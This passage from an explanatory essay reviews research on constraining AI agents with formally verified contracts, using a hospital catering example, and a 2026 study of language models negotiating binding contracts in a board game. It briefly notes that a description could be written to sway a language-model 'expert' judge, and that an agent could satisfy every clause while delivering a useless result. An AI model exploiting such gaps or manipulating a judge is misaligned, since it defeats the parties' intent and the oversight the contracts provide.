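For the hospital, the second assumption fails if the bank can charge a fee that the description leaves out. The agent would then have a valid proof, but the payment would still break the limit.

They also prove that a standard contract of this kind has only three possible outcomes. It never starts, it pays out after the agent has proved that the agreed goal is met, or the Airlock ends it by an agreed procedure, such as a refund at the deadline. The hospital would need to choose that procedure carefully, because ending the contract automatically would leave patients without meals. The Airlock can also correct a problem instead of ending the contract, which here might mean switching to a basic menu at a fixed price.

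The proof covers only the Airlock's records. For it to apply to the real world, the records must stay true and the clauses must be enough to give the protection the parties want. The proof works well for money and documents, which the Airlock can hold, but less well for food, because the Airlock can record only that somebody reported a delivery. For a question such as whether a meal is acceptable, the parties can appoint an "expert", which may be a person or a language model with fixed instructions, and treat its verdict as final. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that someone could write a description to win a favourable verdict.

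Even a perfect proof doesn't show that the clauses say what the parties meant. In one of their examples, a travel contract requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require the dates to match, so the agent can satisfy every clause and still deliver a useless trip. The hospital's page has a similar gap. It limits the bill to £50,000 a month but doesn't say that the hospital pays nothing for meals that never arrive, so a £50,000 bill for a month without food would be within the limit.

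Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using "formalizer" agents to find such gaps. The agents would draft clauses from what the parties want, explain them in ordinary language, and look for results that the clauses allow but the parties would not want. The manager would see the month with no food and ask for another clause. The parties would again rely on a smart reader whose explanation could be wrong, much as clear signing depends on honest descriptions. But the software now has to explain only one page, and the manager can judge an unwanted result without knowing formal languages.

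The researchers have checked their mathematics with Lean, a program for verifying proofs, but have not yet tested whether the approach is useful in practice. An agent may fail to find a proof in time, even for a harmless action. The paper also covers only one agent working under one contract, whereas the hospital and the caterer would each have their own.

### Agreements in code and in ordinary language

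*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compared agreements that agents wrote in code with agreements they left in ordinary language. Two copies of the same language model played a board game as Red and Blue. Each had to cross a board of 16 squares, giving up a chip that matched the colour of each square it moved onto. Each started with two green chips and 14 of its own colour. A player scored 20 points for reaching the goal, plus five for every chip left, and nothing if it didn't reach it.

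On some boards, Red could reach the goal alone but Blue needed at least one red chip. The table gives the scores when Blue needs exactly one and the players take the shortest route of six moves.

| | Red | Blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Red gives Blue one chip | 65 | 75 | 140 |
| Blue gives two chips for one | 75 | 65 | 140 |

Both players gain from the two-for-one trade, but it becomes difficult when one has to pay now and the other later. In one version of the game, players promised to pay for each other's future moves but could break the promise.

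Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a binding contract before the first move. One coded form listed the squares that each player would pay for on the other's behalf, and the game made the payments automatically. A player that had run out of the promised chips scored zero. In a second coded form, each player could promise up to 20 of its final points to the other. For both forms, a separate language model turned the conversation into a short structured record, and the contract took effect only if both players accepted it. The ordinary-language form had no final text. The whole conversation served as the contract, and the separate model read it at every turn to decide whether it covered a move.

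The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and Haiku 4.5, on 80 boards. The agents did poorly when one player was in a stronger position, but contracts they negotiated themselves could improve cooperation beyond what ordinary trading achieved. The researchers also report that the model interpreting the contracts was highly accurate.

The coded forms would suit an approver better, because the approver accepts one short record before anything binds. With the ordinary-language form, the hospital's manager would be approving a whole conversation, and a careless concession by the hospital's agent halfway through would bind the hospital. The manager would also have to trust whichever model later interpreted the conversation, without knowing in advance what it would decide.

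The game is very different from a supply contract. The agreements covered a few squares or a number of points, no person had to approve them, and each model played only against itself. The best models of late 2026 are also much stronger than these six. The result is evidence that binding promises help, but not that long or intricate ones do. In ContractSim, models gained little from adding conditional clauses to catering contracts, but nothing forced either side to comply. In the board game, the software enforced the contract, and a few simple terms were enough to help.
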